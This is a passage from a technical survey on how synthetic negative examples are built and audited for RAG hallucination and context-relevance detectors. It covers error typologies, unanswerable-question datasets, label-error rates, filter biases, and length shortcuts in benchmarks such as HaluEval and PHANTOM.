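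*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator of wrong answers against a detector. Both start from the same small model, and the questions come from HotpotQA. The detector judges each wrong answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of attempts in which the detector misses the error, or zero if it misses every time. This favours errors that are hard but not impossible to detect.

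A generator can also get past the detector by writing a correct answer. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues reward an answer only if it lacks the dataset's correct answer or contains a name found in neither the question nor the documents. They also penalise refusals and empty replies. Without the first check, none of ten answers they inspected by hand was really hallucinated, compared with nine of ten with all the checks. The checks would still reward "Builders finished it in 1871" because it lacks the correct date, even though the lighthouse history supports it.

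Yang and colleagues compared this method with a fixed generator on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 faithfulness tests. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful answers. The detector started at 82.5. One round with the fixed generator raised its score to 83.3, but a second lowered it to 73.6. With the trained generator, the score rose to 83.8 and then 84.4. The result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that training on more data from the same prompt can eventually make a detector worse.

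### Rewriting a long answer by error type

The recipes built on HotpotQA and SQuAD start from short answers, where changing a name often changes everything. A long answer can contain one error among many supported statements. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Face4RAG*, started from WebCPM, a Chinese dataset of long answers based on web pages, and had GPT-4 rewrite each answer once for every type of error. They took their typology from reading-comprehension questions in China's college entrance examination. It has nine types:

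| Error type | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | any answer | adds something the context does not contain |
| Contradiction | energy drinks help to relieve fatigue | energy drinks cause fatigue |
| Entity inversion | a silkworm takes 25–32 days to spin its cocoon, then spends 15–18 as a pupa | the two periods change places |
| Conflation | in sunscreen, inorganic chemicals reflect light and organic ones absorb ultraviolet | both kinds do both |
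| Conceptual substitution | people care about a balanced diet | people care about the organic quality of their diet |
| Overgeneralisation | spiders come out at night | insects come out at night |
| Causal confusion | big data spreads as information technology develops | big data makes information technology develop |
| Sufficient and necessary conditions | a scholarship requires good grades, good character and social practice | good grades and character are enough |
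| False inclusion | exercise improves heart and lung fitness and strengthens muscles | exercise improves heart and lung fitness, such as stronger muscles |

A tenth prompt asks for any other logical error. Hallucinations come in three levels of difficulty. The easiest are completely off topic, and the next hardest are on topic but unsupported. The hardest mix supported and unsupported content in one sentence, such as "The lamp burned paraffin until 1924, when a Swedish engineer replaced it."

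GPT-4 also paraphrased correct answers and replaced words in them with synonyms, so signs of rewriting alone do not mark an answer as wrong. Twelve human annotators then split every answer into segments and checked each segment against the context. This makes Face4RAG much more expensive per example than the other datasets and keeps it small. It has 1,299 answers, about 70 percent of them faulty.

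The typology helps identify which errors a detector misses. Ragas, using GPT-4, flagged 99 percent of the contradictions but only half of the causal confusions, probably because it can lose the word linking cause and effect when it splits an answer into statements. A benchmark of replaced names would not reveal this weakness. However, when Xu and colleagues collected ordinary answers from six models, errors of logic like these accounted for only 7 percent of the unfaithful ones.

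Mishra and colleagues also rewrite by type, but they put several errors into one text. ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert the errors one at a time and tag each one, so the data shows where every error is. Besides entity and relation errors, they insert false sentences, invented things, subjective opinions and unverifiable claims, all in roughly equal shares. The Wikipedia passages contain 3.1 errors on average. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) uses a similar method with newer models. One model writes tasks from 4,500 Wikipedia documents, and another writes the responses and inserts the errors.

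A typology can also come from a detector's failures. *PrefixNLI* (2025) trained a detector, studied the errors it missed, and wrote synthetic examples of the same kinds, including claims that the source suggests but doesn't state and details that were slightly altered. Training on these examples improved the detector.

In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) object that edits centred on entities make text incoherent and cover few kinds of error. They cite Mishra and colleagues as an example, though the criticism fits Faithfulness-QA better, since only two of the six error types in Mishra's recipe involve replacing a single phrase. Huang, Feng and colleagues instead ask a model for a normal answer while disabling 100 of its retrieval heads, the internal components that copy information from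 the context. The model then makes mistakes without being told to. This requires access to the model's internals, and the developer can't choose the error or be sure that one will occur.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Element changed | Closeness to the context | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping, as in Saad-Falcon and colleagues | whole answer | none | almost nothing once the answers exist | off-topic answer |
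| Prompted contradiction, as in Saad-Falcon and colleagues | whole answer | same subject, with uncontrolled details | one output from a small open model | wrong answer of no fixed type |
| Entity substitution, as in Ju and colleagues | one name in the context | context and answer conflict over one name | 5.5 hours on one ordinary machine for 99,094 samples | true answer that the context no longer supports |
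| Prompting by pattern, as in Li and colleagues | whole answer | draws on the passage but may invent | two ChatGPT candidates and a selection | wrong name, or the wrong level of detail |
| Rewriting by type, as in Xu and colleagues | part of a long answer | most of the answer usually stays supported | GPT-4 rewriting and human annotation | altered fact or faulty logical link |

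## How are mismatched questions and contexts made?

A negative example for context relevance needs only a mismatched question and context, not an answer. A developer can make one by changing the question, as in IBM's recipe, or the context, as in ARES. The mismatch can be obvious or very slight. Every question in the table is paired with the same context, the three sentences about the Marrow Point lighthouse, which was finished in 1871, lit by paraffin until the keepers switched to electricity in 1924, and closed in 1988.

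| Source of the question | Question | Fit with the lighthouse passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random question | Which river flows through Vienna? | nothing in common |
| Question from a neighbouring passage | How many fishing boats used Marrow Point harbour? | same place, but no boats |
| Question written to be unanswerable | When did the keepers switch the foghorn to electricity? | only the foghorn is missing, and "1924" looks like an answer |
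| User's question, for which a search returned the passage | Who was the last keeper of the Marrow Point lighthouse? | mentions keepers and the closure, but names nobody |

### Random and neighbouring questions

A program can make random mismatches by shuffling a dataset's questions among its passages. This takes almost no effort, and the labels are nearly always right, because a passage rarely answers a question about something else. But a detector can recognise most of these pairs because the question and passage share few words, so it learns little from them about whether a passage contains an answer.

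A question from a neighbouring passage at least shares a subject with the context. Developers often find such passages with TF-IDF, which scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. *AGent* (2023) describes a pipeline that pairs each SQuAD question with the ten highest-scoring paragraphs other than its own. Of the 975,520 resulting pairs, only 89,432 (about 9 percent) passed the pipeline's filter for challenging cases, and a final step left 50,404. On HotpotQA, where the candidates were pairs of distracting articles, the filter kept about 2 percent. Evidently, most passages that share words with a question are still easy to rule out.

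### Questions that people wrote to be unanswerable

People can write harder mismatches because they can target specific information that the text lacks. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers add 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, creating SQuAD 2.0. Padhi and colleagues list this dataset among their seeds as SQuAD v2.

Each question had to be about the same people, places or things as the paragraph, because a program could otherwise detect the mismatch by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer, meaning a phrase of the type the question asks for. If a question asks for a company and the paragraph mentions none, a model can reject the question without understanding it or the paragraph.

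The crowdworkers went through a whole article, using the existing answerable questions as inspiration. For each paragraph, they wrote up to five questions that were unanswerable from its text and highlighted a plausible wrong answer to each. The instructions showed them how to adapt an existing question, such as by changing "according to the United Nations Development Programme" to "according to the local government". Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $10.50 an hour and suggested spending seven minutes on each paragraph. They dropped the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, to remove the work of people who had struggled with the task and given up.

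One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, and the phrase highlighted as a plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act." When people or the models of the time wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the highlighted phrase about half the time.

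Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions. The writer had swapped a name, number or date in 21 of them, used an antonym in 20, and added or removed a negation in 9. Another 15 asked about something incompatible with the text, 4 set a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets, and 24 asked for something the paragraph doesn't imply. The other 7 were answerable after all.

They also compared the crowdworkers' questions with two kinds of automatically generated negatives. One pairs a SQuAD question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF. The other edits the question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. They trained three question-answering models on each kind of negative and tested them on that same kind. Every test set had the same answerable questions and roughly as many unanswerable ones.

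Here, unlike for detectors, F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, averaged over all questions. On an unanswerable question, a model gets full marks for abstaining and zero for any answer.

| Model | F1 with TF-IDF pairs | F1 with rule-based edits | F1 with crowdworkers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
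| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best model scored 15.4 points lower on the crowdworkers' questions than on the TF-IDF pairs. The rule-based edits were the easiest, even though an edited question stays closer to its paragraph than a question from elsewhere in the article. So being on topic isn't enough to make a negative hard. The rules make the same few edits repeatedly, and a model trained on them can probably learn to detect them.

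The 2018 comparison shows that these automatic mismatches are easy for a model trained on the same kind. It doesn't show how a model trained on them would do on the crowdworkers' questions, which would be a better measure of their value as training data. It also predates generators that can write a question to order. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a review, describes a 2019 project that trained a model on machine-written unanswerable questions and reached an F1 of 83 percent on SQuAD 2.0. The automatic negatives in the 2018 comparison were made by matching and substituting words, so negatives from a prompted language model like IBM's generator may not be as easy.

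### Passages that a search returns

In a working RAG system, mismatches arise unintentionally when the search component returns passages that look right but lack the answer. In *Knowing When You Don’t Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) collected similar cases in 18 languages for the NoMIRACL dataset. They hired 31 native speakers, who wrote questions after reading 100-word snippets from Wikipedia. The questions therefore do not come from search engine logs, but their writers had not seen the passages that the search would return.

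A search system fetched up to ten passages for each question, and annotators judged whether each one was relevant. If none was, the question went into the non-relevant subset, which has 24,825 questions. For example, when the question was what the AC button on a calculator stands for, the system fetched a passage about calculator keyboards and another about AC voltage controllers. In a quality check, reviewers agreed with the annotators on over 80 percent of the judgments.

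Thakur and colleagues then asked language models whether any of the passages contained the answer. On the non-relevant subset, GPT-4 wrongly answered yes 35.5 percent of the time, and the Llama 2 models did so more than 80 percent of the time. These models are long out of date, but the differences between languages are still informative. Errors were least common in Swahili and Yoruba, which have small Wikipedias. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the search found fewer closely related passages in those languages, which made the mismatches easier to detect.

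Fine-tuning on part of NoMIRACL did not reliably improve models, even though its data was judged by humans. Llama 3 8B found more of the answers that were present, but the rate at which it reported an answer when there was none rose from 26.8 to 44.7 percent. Mistral 7B got worse on both measures.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a passage is. They give a model one question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

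DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

One study compared passages from a search system with passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, after removing any that stated or implied the correct answer. Top search results reranked by a second model were the most distracting on average. The least distracting were passages that Claude wrote on a related topic, such as one giving Robert Todd Lincoln's date of birth for a question about Abraham Lincoln's. Claude's passages were more distracting when they stated a wrong answer and then hedged or denied it.

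This raises a concern about IBM's non-relevant questions, which are also on topic and intentionally unanswerable. A generator instructed to write such questions may produce milder mismatches than a search system does by accident. The evidence is indirect, though, because Amiraz and colleagues varied the passage instead of the question and tested question-answering models rather than detectors.

Distracting passages reduce accuracy even when the context also includes a passage that contains the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.6 percent of questions correctly with the right passage alone, 80.1 percent with a weakly distracting passage added, and 73.9 percent with a strongly distracting one. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) put four distractors around one relevant passage and found accuracy 5 to 9 points lower with strong distractors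 than with weak ones. They also cite an earlier finding that random passages do no harm.

Search systems rank text by similarity, so they favour such passages. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built groups of nearly identical tables in which only one table answers the question. One question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. A table for the wrong periods outscores the right one because it contains the value "14" for days overdue. The best search model ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0 percent of questions, but ranked the right table first for only 18.2 percent.

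A developer can use this weakness to make negatives. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test that replaces the passages containing the answer with five that the search ranked highly but that lack it. Each question appears both with and without its answer, so a detector can't predict the label from the question alone, which it might be able to do with IBM's data.

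### Relevant or sufficient?

The lighthouse passage is relevant, in the ordinary sense, to the question about the foghorn, but it doesn't answer the question. Whether the pair is a negative depends on whether the label means "relevant" or "answers the question".

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, a definition similar to that of Filice and colleagues. Applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and a context with a misprinted date can be sufficient. Readers may combine facts but not guess. A context that says only "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Likewise, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which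 country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but mentioning a train trip from Paris to Marseille would.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, applied this definition correctly to 93 percent of 115 hand-labelled cases. Checking only whether the context contained the reference answer gave the correct label in 81 percent.

*UMBRELA* (2024), a tool for grading search results with a language model, uses the same four grades as the human assessors at NIST, the US standards agency. Grade 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query, and grade 1 means that it seems related but doesn't answer it. Grade 2 means that the answer is unclear or partly hidden, and grade 3 means that the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

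A yes-or-no label needs a cutoff on this scale. The lighthouse passage counts as relevant to the foghorn question if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, but not if it is between 1 and 2. Trappolini and colleagues use the higher cutoff, since they count a passage as relevant only if it contains the information needed to answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues use the lower one, since they required the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to be relevant to the paragraph. A developer who used those questions as negatives for context relevance would be labeling as irrelevant the pairs that Rajpurkar and colleagues considered relevant.

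The choice of cut can change a large share of the labels. Suppose a search returns 100 contexts, of which 50 are sufficient, 30 are on topic but insufficient, and 20 are off topic. The lower cut counts only the 20 off-topic contexts as failures, while the higher cut also counts the 30 on-topic but insufficient ones, for a total of 50. A detector that had learned the higher cut perfectly would have a precision of only 0.40 on a test that used the lower one, because only 20 of the 50 contexts it flagged would be labeled as failures.

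When a question is on topic but the context cannot answer it, the problem is better described as one of answerability than of context relevance. This distinction matters most for questions that need several passages. In IBM's example about James Henry Miller's wife, the document's two entries answer the question only when combined, so a filter that dropped every insufficient passage would discard both. It is therefore better to test single passages for relevance and the whole context for sufficiency.

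The system should also respond differently to the two failures. It should discard off-topic context and search again, perhaps with a reworded query. If the context is on topic but insufficient, the system should keep it and search for the missing information, then refuse to answer if it finds none.

A detector can't determine from the question and context whether a second search would help. For a NoMIRACL question about who won the 2022 Abel Prize, a mathematics award, the search returned passages about the prize's history and nomination rules. The dataset's copies of Wikipedia date from early 2019 and March 2022, and the winner is announced each March, so the copies probably didn't name the 2022 winner, and refusing to answer was the right response.

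In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) make questions of this kind on purpose. They extract key phrases from a document collection, find recent news articles on the same subjects, and have a language model write a question from each article. They search the collection with each question and keep it only if none of the returned passages answers it. For vague questions such as "Is a pet allowed?", they also accept a request for clarification as a response.

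Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, suggest answering from the model's own knowledge instead. In four question-answering datasets, they found that the top five passages lacked the answer for 24 to 35 percent of questions, so the choice comes up often. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases with insufficient context, largely from their own knowledge. Refusing every time would lose those correct answers, but a system meant to answer only from its documents still has to refuse.

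## How often is a synthetic negative mislabelled?

Developers label a synthetic negative according to the instruction they gave the generator. If the generator didn't follow that instruction, the label is wrong, and nothing in the data shows the error. The share of faulty items in published audits ranges from about 1 percent to a third, partly because the audits count different things as faults.

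### How a label goes wrong

A model prompted for a wrong answer can give one that is correct but vague, such as "In the 1920s" for the date of the switch at the Marrow Point lighthouse. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) request such answers on purpose in *MedHallu*, a dataset that pairs 10,000 medical questions with generated wrong answers. One of its four error categories is incomplete information, illustrated by the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria" to the question of how penicillin treats strep throat. That answer leaves a lot out, but most documents about penicillin would support it.

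The largest category in MedHallu, with 76 percent of the items, is misinterpretation of the question. In the example, someone asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer explains that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. This answer doesn't address the question, but it may well be grounded in the context. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite rule for its test set, HaluBench, where an answer that is wrong for the question but consistent with the context counts as faithful. The vitamin C answer could therefore be labelled a hallucination in MedHallu and faithful in HaluBench. A developer who merged the two datasets would add label errors even if both generators had followed their instructions perfectly.

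The context may also happen to support the wrong answer. Suppose the generator is given the lighthouse history and outputs "In 1926". The developer then adds more retrieved passages to make the context realistic. If one of them dates the switch to 1926, the answer is now grounded.

A question labelled unanswerable may be answerable by inference. The lighthouse history doesn't include the number of years the lighthouse ran on electricity, but a reader can work it out by subtracting 1924 from 1988. Automatically pairing questions with different passages can also produce mislabelled negatives because, as Rajpurkar and colleagues point out, the new passage may contain a paraphrase of the answer.

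Answers labelled "correct" can also be unfaithful. Chen and colleagues describe an answer that dates the Battle of Gettysburg correctly but adds that it caused over 50,000 casualties. The answer is unfaithful because that figure isn't in the context, which states only that the battle had the most casualties of the war. Their annotator guidelines include a subtler case, where the answer calls Pete Docter Pixar's chief creative officer but his title isn't in the article. A generator that expands a short answer into a sentence, as IBM's does, can easily add a detail like this.

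### What audits have found

Many synthetic datasets come with no audit, and a reader can easily miss that. Li and colleagues report no human check of HaluEval's 30,000 generated items, which include all the question-answering ones. They do report very high agreement among human labellers, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that figure is for 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses.

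Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the highest failure rate, in *HAD*. They had GPT-4o insert 11 types of error into correct texts and then screen the results. Two members of the team independently judged 1,240 of the items that had passed, and only 66.4 percent met every requirement. The two judges disagreed on about a fifth of the items. An item could fail even if it contained an error, because the error was of the wrong type or GPT-4o had marked the wrong words as faulty. The rate of wrong yes-or-no labels must therefore be below a third, but the paper doesn't give it. The totals imply that the team repaired roughly 300 of the failures by hand and dropped about 120.

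HaluBench measures this more directly. Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o change correct answers as little as possible while making them inconsistent with the context. In one item, the answer is that the Rams kicked the longest field goal of the game, but theirs was 41 yards and the Chiefs' was 42. Expert annotators checked 50 examples from each of four datasets, including original answers, and agreed with 94 percent of the labels. Agreement was lowest, at 90 percent, for questions about financial documents. With only five disagreements in 50 examples, the true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 percent. For all 200 examples, the range is about 4 to 11 percent.

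Two other audits found fewer faults. For *FaithEval* (2024), Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues had a language model rewrite contexts so that they no longer answered the question. One rewritten context compares carpooling and transit in Dallas in 2015, while the question is about 2009. Human annotators voted on whether each context lacked the answer, and agreement was over 98 percent. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes NegHalu, a test set made by adding negation to existing examples and relabelling them. After an automatic check, its authors read all 1,950 examples and revised 27 that were nonsensical or factually incorrect.

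| Audit | Items checked | What counted as a fault | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | 1,240 | not an error of the intended type, or another requirement unmet | 33.6% |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | 100 | "unanswerable" question has an answer | 7% |
| Ravi and colleagues | 200 | annotator disagrees with the label | about 6% |
| Ming and colleagues | about 2,400 | "unanswerable" context contains an answer | probably under 2% |
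| *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* | 1,950 | nonsense or factual error | 1.4% |

Padhi and colleagues report no audit of IBM's data. HaluBench is probably the closest comparison for their wrong answers, since in both a model read the context and turned a correct answer into a plausible wrong one. SQuAD 2.0 is the closest comparison for their unanswerable questions, although people wrote the ones in SQuAD 2.0. Both suggest an error rate of 5 or 10 percent rather than 1, but neither shows how well IBM's unnamed generator followed its prompt.

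### What filters catch and miss

The cheapest filter is an entailment model, a classifier trained on data like MNLI. Pandit, Xu and colleagues use one to discard "wrong" answers that merely reword the correct one. For a generated answer H and a correct answer G, they compute

E(H, G) = min(NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H))

where NLI(x → y) is the model's confidence that y follows from x. They keep H only if E is below 0.75. Two paraphrases entail each other, so both values are high and H goes out.

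Because the formula takes the smaller value, E is low for a true answer that is less specific than the correct one, and the filter keeps this supported answer as a hallucination. For example, "The switch was in 1924" entails "The switch was in the 1920s", but the reverse does not hold. The same happens with a correct answer that is completely different from G, such as a second valid reason when the question asks why. The filter does not use the context, which alone determines whether an answer is grounded.

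Labelling real outputs by comparing them with a reference answer also produces errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic and human labels on 900 open-domain question-answer pairs. All the automatic methods agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other. One reason is that a strict comparison penalises correct details that the reference leaves out.

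A second language model can also read the context. Ming and colleagues used one to check that the context supports the intended answer and no other. Ruling out other answers would catch the lighthouse passage with the extra date. For their hardest task, in which two documents contradict each other, they had three people judge every item instead of relying on this check.

For *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) used models both to write claims and to check them. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one claim for each of 86,024 web documents, and half of the claims were meant to be grounded. Qwen3-32B then classified each claim, and the researchers deleted the 3.5 percent where its verdict differed from the intended label. Next, Llama and a Mistral model compared Qwen's verdict and explanation with those of a much smaller model. The researchers kept an item only if both models chose Qwen's,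 which left 75,360 items.

The 3.5 percent is not an error rate, because some of the deleted labels were presumably right and Qwen wrong, and the filter can't catch an error that both models make. On LLM-AggreFact, where people labelled claims that models had actually made, the same Qwen model has a balanced accuracy of only 77.6 percent. Its near-perfect agreement with Llama's labels may mean that the labels were correct, but it also suggests that most of the claims were easy. Llama, which wrote the claims, was also one of the two final judges.

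### Keeping only what fools a judge

The filters above discard items when a model's verdict differs from the label. Some developers instead keep the wrong answers that a model accepts, because they want difficult examples. This can also keep mislabelled negatives, since a good model accepts those too.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 "wrong" answers and 5 percent of them are actually correct. A judge passes 90 percent of the correct ones as grounded, and it is fooled by 10 percent of the truly wrong ones. A developer who keeps whatever the judge passes gets this:

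| | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 950 | 95 |
| Mislabelled | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The share of mislabelled items has risen from 5 percent to 45 / 140, or 32 percent. In general, if e is the original error rate and the filter keeps a fraction m of the mislabelled items and s of the sound ones, the new rate is em / (em + (1 − e)s). For a given e, the new rate depends only on the ratio of m to s, which is nine to one here. A better judge raises this ratio and so makes the problem worse. A perfect detector would flag only 95 of the 140 surviving items and appear to have a recall of 68 percent.

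Keeping only the answers that the judge flags leaves 855 sound items and 5 mislabelled ones, a mislabelling rate of 0.6 percent, but it discards every unfaithful answer that the judge misses. The judge would then score perfectly on the filtered set. To avoid this, people can check the 140 items that the judge passed, remove the 45 mislabelled ones and return the 95 hard ones to the set. This takes about a seventh of the work of checking everything.

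MedHallu selects for difficulty by giving three models the question, the right answer and the generated one, but not the source text. It keeps a generated answer if at least one model picks it over the right answer, and puts those that all three pick in the "hard" tier. The entailment check removes some mislabelled items but lets incomplete answers through.

The fallback can also select a paraphrase of the correct answer as a negative. If no candidate passes after several attempts, the pipeline takes the one most similar to the correct answer. In the published algorithm, the pool includes candidates that failed the entailment check, and one that failed because it paraphrased the correct answer would be the most similar.

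Pandit, Xu and colleagues found that a Qwen model recognised 54 percent of the incomplete answers and 77 percent of the fabricated evidence. They conclude that partial truths are harder to detect than fabrications. That is probably true, but some of the incomplete answers may also have been mislabelled, in which case the model was right to accept them. Given the source text, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.947 on easy items and 0.811 on hard ones, but some of that gap may also come from wrong labels, and without a human check we can't tell how much.

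In a related method, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, trained a detector on wrong answers from MedHallu and HaluEval, ordered from easiest to hardest. They measured difficulty as the probability that the context supports the answer, as estimated by MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model. The wrong answers in the hardest third of MedHallu averaged 0.39, compared with 0.25 for ordinary failed answers from a language model. They take this as confirmation that theirs are better negatives, but the higher scores could equally be a sign of label errors, which would be concentrated at the end of training.

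They acknowledge that MiniCheck's mistakes may carry over into the detector. Training still raised average accuracy on three datasets outside the training data from 54.6 to 59.2 percent, so most of the hard negatives were probably labelled correctly. However, those three datasets come from HaluBench, so the test negatives were also synthetic.

### Wrong labels in training and in testing

In their label-noise experiment on TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues used the annotators' majority labels as the reference and made four faulty sets of labels. For the first, a language model labelled every response. For the second, they replaced majority labels with all the outvoted labels from one dissenting annotator, and for the third, with a random selection of outvoted labels. For the fourth, they flipped labels at random.

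They describe all four as having 15 percent noise, but the language model's labels matched the human ones on only 74.9 percent of responses, so about a quarter of its labels were wrong. The table gives F1, with the unfaithful answer as the positive class. The fine-tuned detector is a Mistral 7B model, and the few-shot judge is a model prompted with three examples.

| Source of labels | Fine-tuned detector, trained on these labels and tested on human ones | Fine-tuned detector, trained on human labels and tested on these | Few-shot judge, tested on these labels |
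|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| Language model | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.929 |
| One dissenting annotator | 0.638 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Random dissenting labels | 0.632 | 0.612 | 0.636 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.613 |

Faulty training labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's score by 0.02 to 0.03. The few-shot judge's score hardly changed when its three examples came from noisy data. These are small effects for a test set of 645 responses, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also chose the fine-tuned detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test set, which could hide some of the damage, because moving the threshold can correct a detector that noise has made too lenient. Random label flips did as much harm in training as the other kinds of noise, so the training results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that response-dependent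 noise, as opposed to random noise, hinders detection significantly.

Faulty test labels matter much more, above all for the few-shot judge. Its score jumps to 0.929, and the source of the model-written labels helps explain why. Those labels are almost certainly the verdicts of the plain LLM judge, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues don't name the model that wrote them, but they say it used the same prompt as the plain judge. That judge's accuracy on the human labels is also 74.9 percent, and its score on the model-written labels is left blank in the paper's table.

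The few-shot judge is the plain judge with three examples added to the prompt, so its score of 0.929 measures how often Claude gives the same verdict with and without them. When Claude misreads a context both times, the test counts the error as a success.

A detector that matched the human labels exactly would have an F1 of 0.694 on this test, which uses the plain judge's labels. The plain judge has the same F1 against the human labels, and swapping predictions and labels doesn't change F1, because it only exchanges false alarms and misses. This perfect detector would rank well below the few-shot judge and slightly below the fine-tuned Mistral model.

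The Mistral model's score also rises, from 0.663 to 0.708, although it is unrelated to Claude and was trained on human labels. Part of this rise may come from a larger positive class, which tends to raise precision. The plain judge's precision and recall imply that it flags about 47 percent of responses, while the annotators found 35 percent unfaithful. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency among several sampled answers, gained more when run on Claude, rising from 0.675 to 0.763. These three detectors score within 0.03 of each other on human labels but up to 0.22 apart on the model's labels, where those more closely related to the labeller score higher.

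Synthetic negatives can create the same loop when one model writes or filters the examples and a related model is tested on them. The resulting bias can work against the related model. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers and picked the more convincing of each pair. It then recognised hallucinations in question answering with 62.6 percent accuracy, compared with 69.8 percent for Claude 2. The selection may have favoured answers that ChatGPT in particular tends to mistake for correct ones, though Claude 2 may simply have been better at the task.

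Using a different model for the labels makes the process less circular, but different models can make the same mistakes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) acknowledges that having one language model mark another's hallucinations is circular. The paper compares test labels from Claude Sonnet 4 with those from Claude Opus 4, a model from the same company, on 224 outputs. People also checked 50 of the marked passages and agreed with the model on 84 percent. With only 50 passages, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent.

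## Can a detector score well without reading the context?

A synthetic dataset with correct labels can still be a poor test if the unfaithful answers look different from the faithful ones. A detector can then learn to recognise that difference and ignore the context. A feature that reveals the label without the context is called a shortcut.

Most shortcuts come from combining a seed dataset with a generator. In a seed dataset, the answer to the question about the Marrow Point lighthouse would be "1924". A generator asked for a wrong answer is more likely to write "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1931." The two answers differ in length, punctuation and author as well as in year. A detector can predict the label from any of the first three differences, and all of them are easier to learn than checking a year against the context.

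### Length

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, considered HaluEval as a test for their detector and rejected it. In its question-answering part, the wrong answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90 percent of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with 5 percent of the wrong ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore be right 92.5 percent of the time on a balanced test. The best cutoff, 27 characters, is right 93.3 percent of the time. Length cutoffs are less accurate on HaluEval's other parts, at 82.6 percent for dialogue and 67.4 percent for summaries.

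ChatGPT did much worse than this rule. Li and colleagues found that it was 76.8 percent accurate on the questions even when they supplied the relevant facts. They suspected that models struggled because the wrong answers look "highly similar" to the correct ones. The answers do differ in length, though their content may be similar. ChatGPT had little opportunity to learn that long answers are wrong, because it had not been trained on HaluEval's labels. A detector can learn this if a developer fine-tunes it or tunes its threshold on the data. So the F1 of 0.996 that one detector reached on HaluEval in tests by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence of careful reading.

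The prompt told ChatGPT to add only about five words, but the average difference of 52 characters is roughly nine English words, so ChatGPT evidently often exceeded the limit. The correct answers are HotpotQA's own short answers, although Friel and Sanyal describe them as ordinary ChatGPT outputs.

A detector that learned the length rule would be useless in most RAG systems, which answer in sentences. It would flag the correct answer "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1924." because it has 50 characters, and pass the wrong answer "In 1931."

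*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset of questions and answers about company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has a similar gap in answer length. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of its answers, each pair with the same question and context. The unfaithful answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every unfaithful answer has at least 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. A detector could therefore identify half of the faithful answers by word count alone, without accepting any unfaithful ones. A cutoff at 55 words would classify about three quarters of all the answers correctly.

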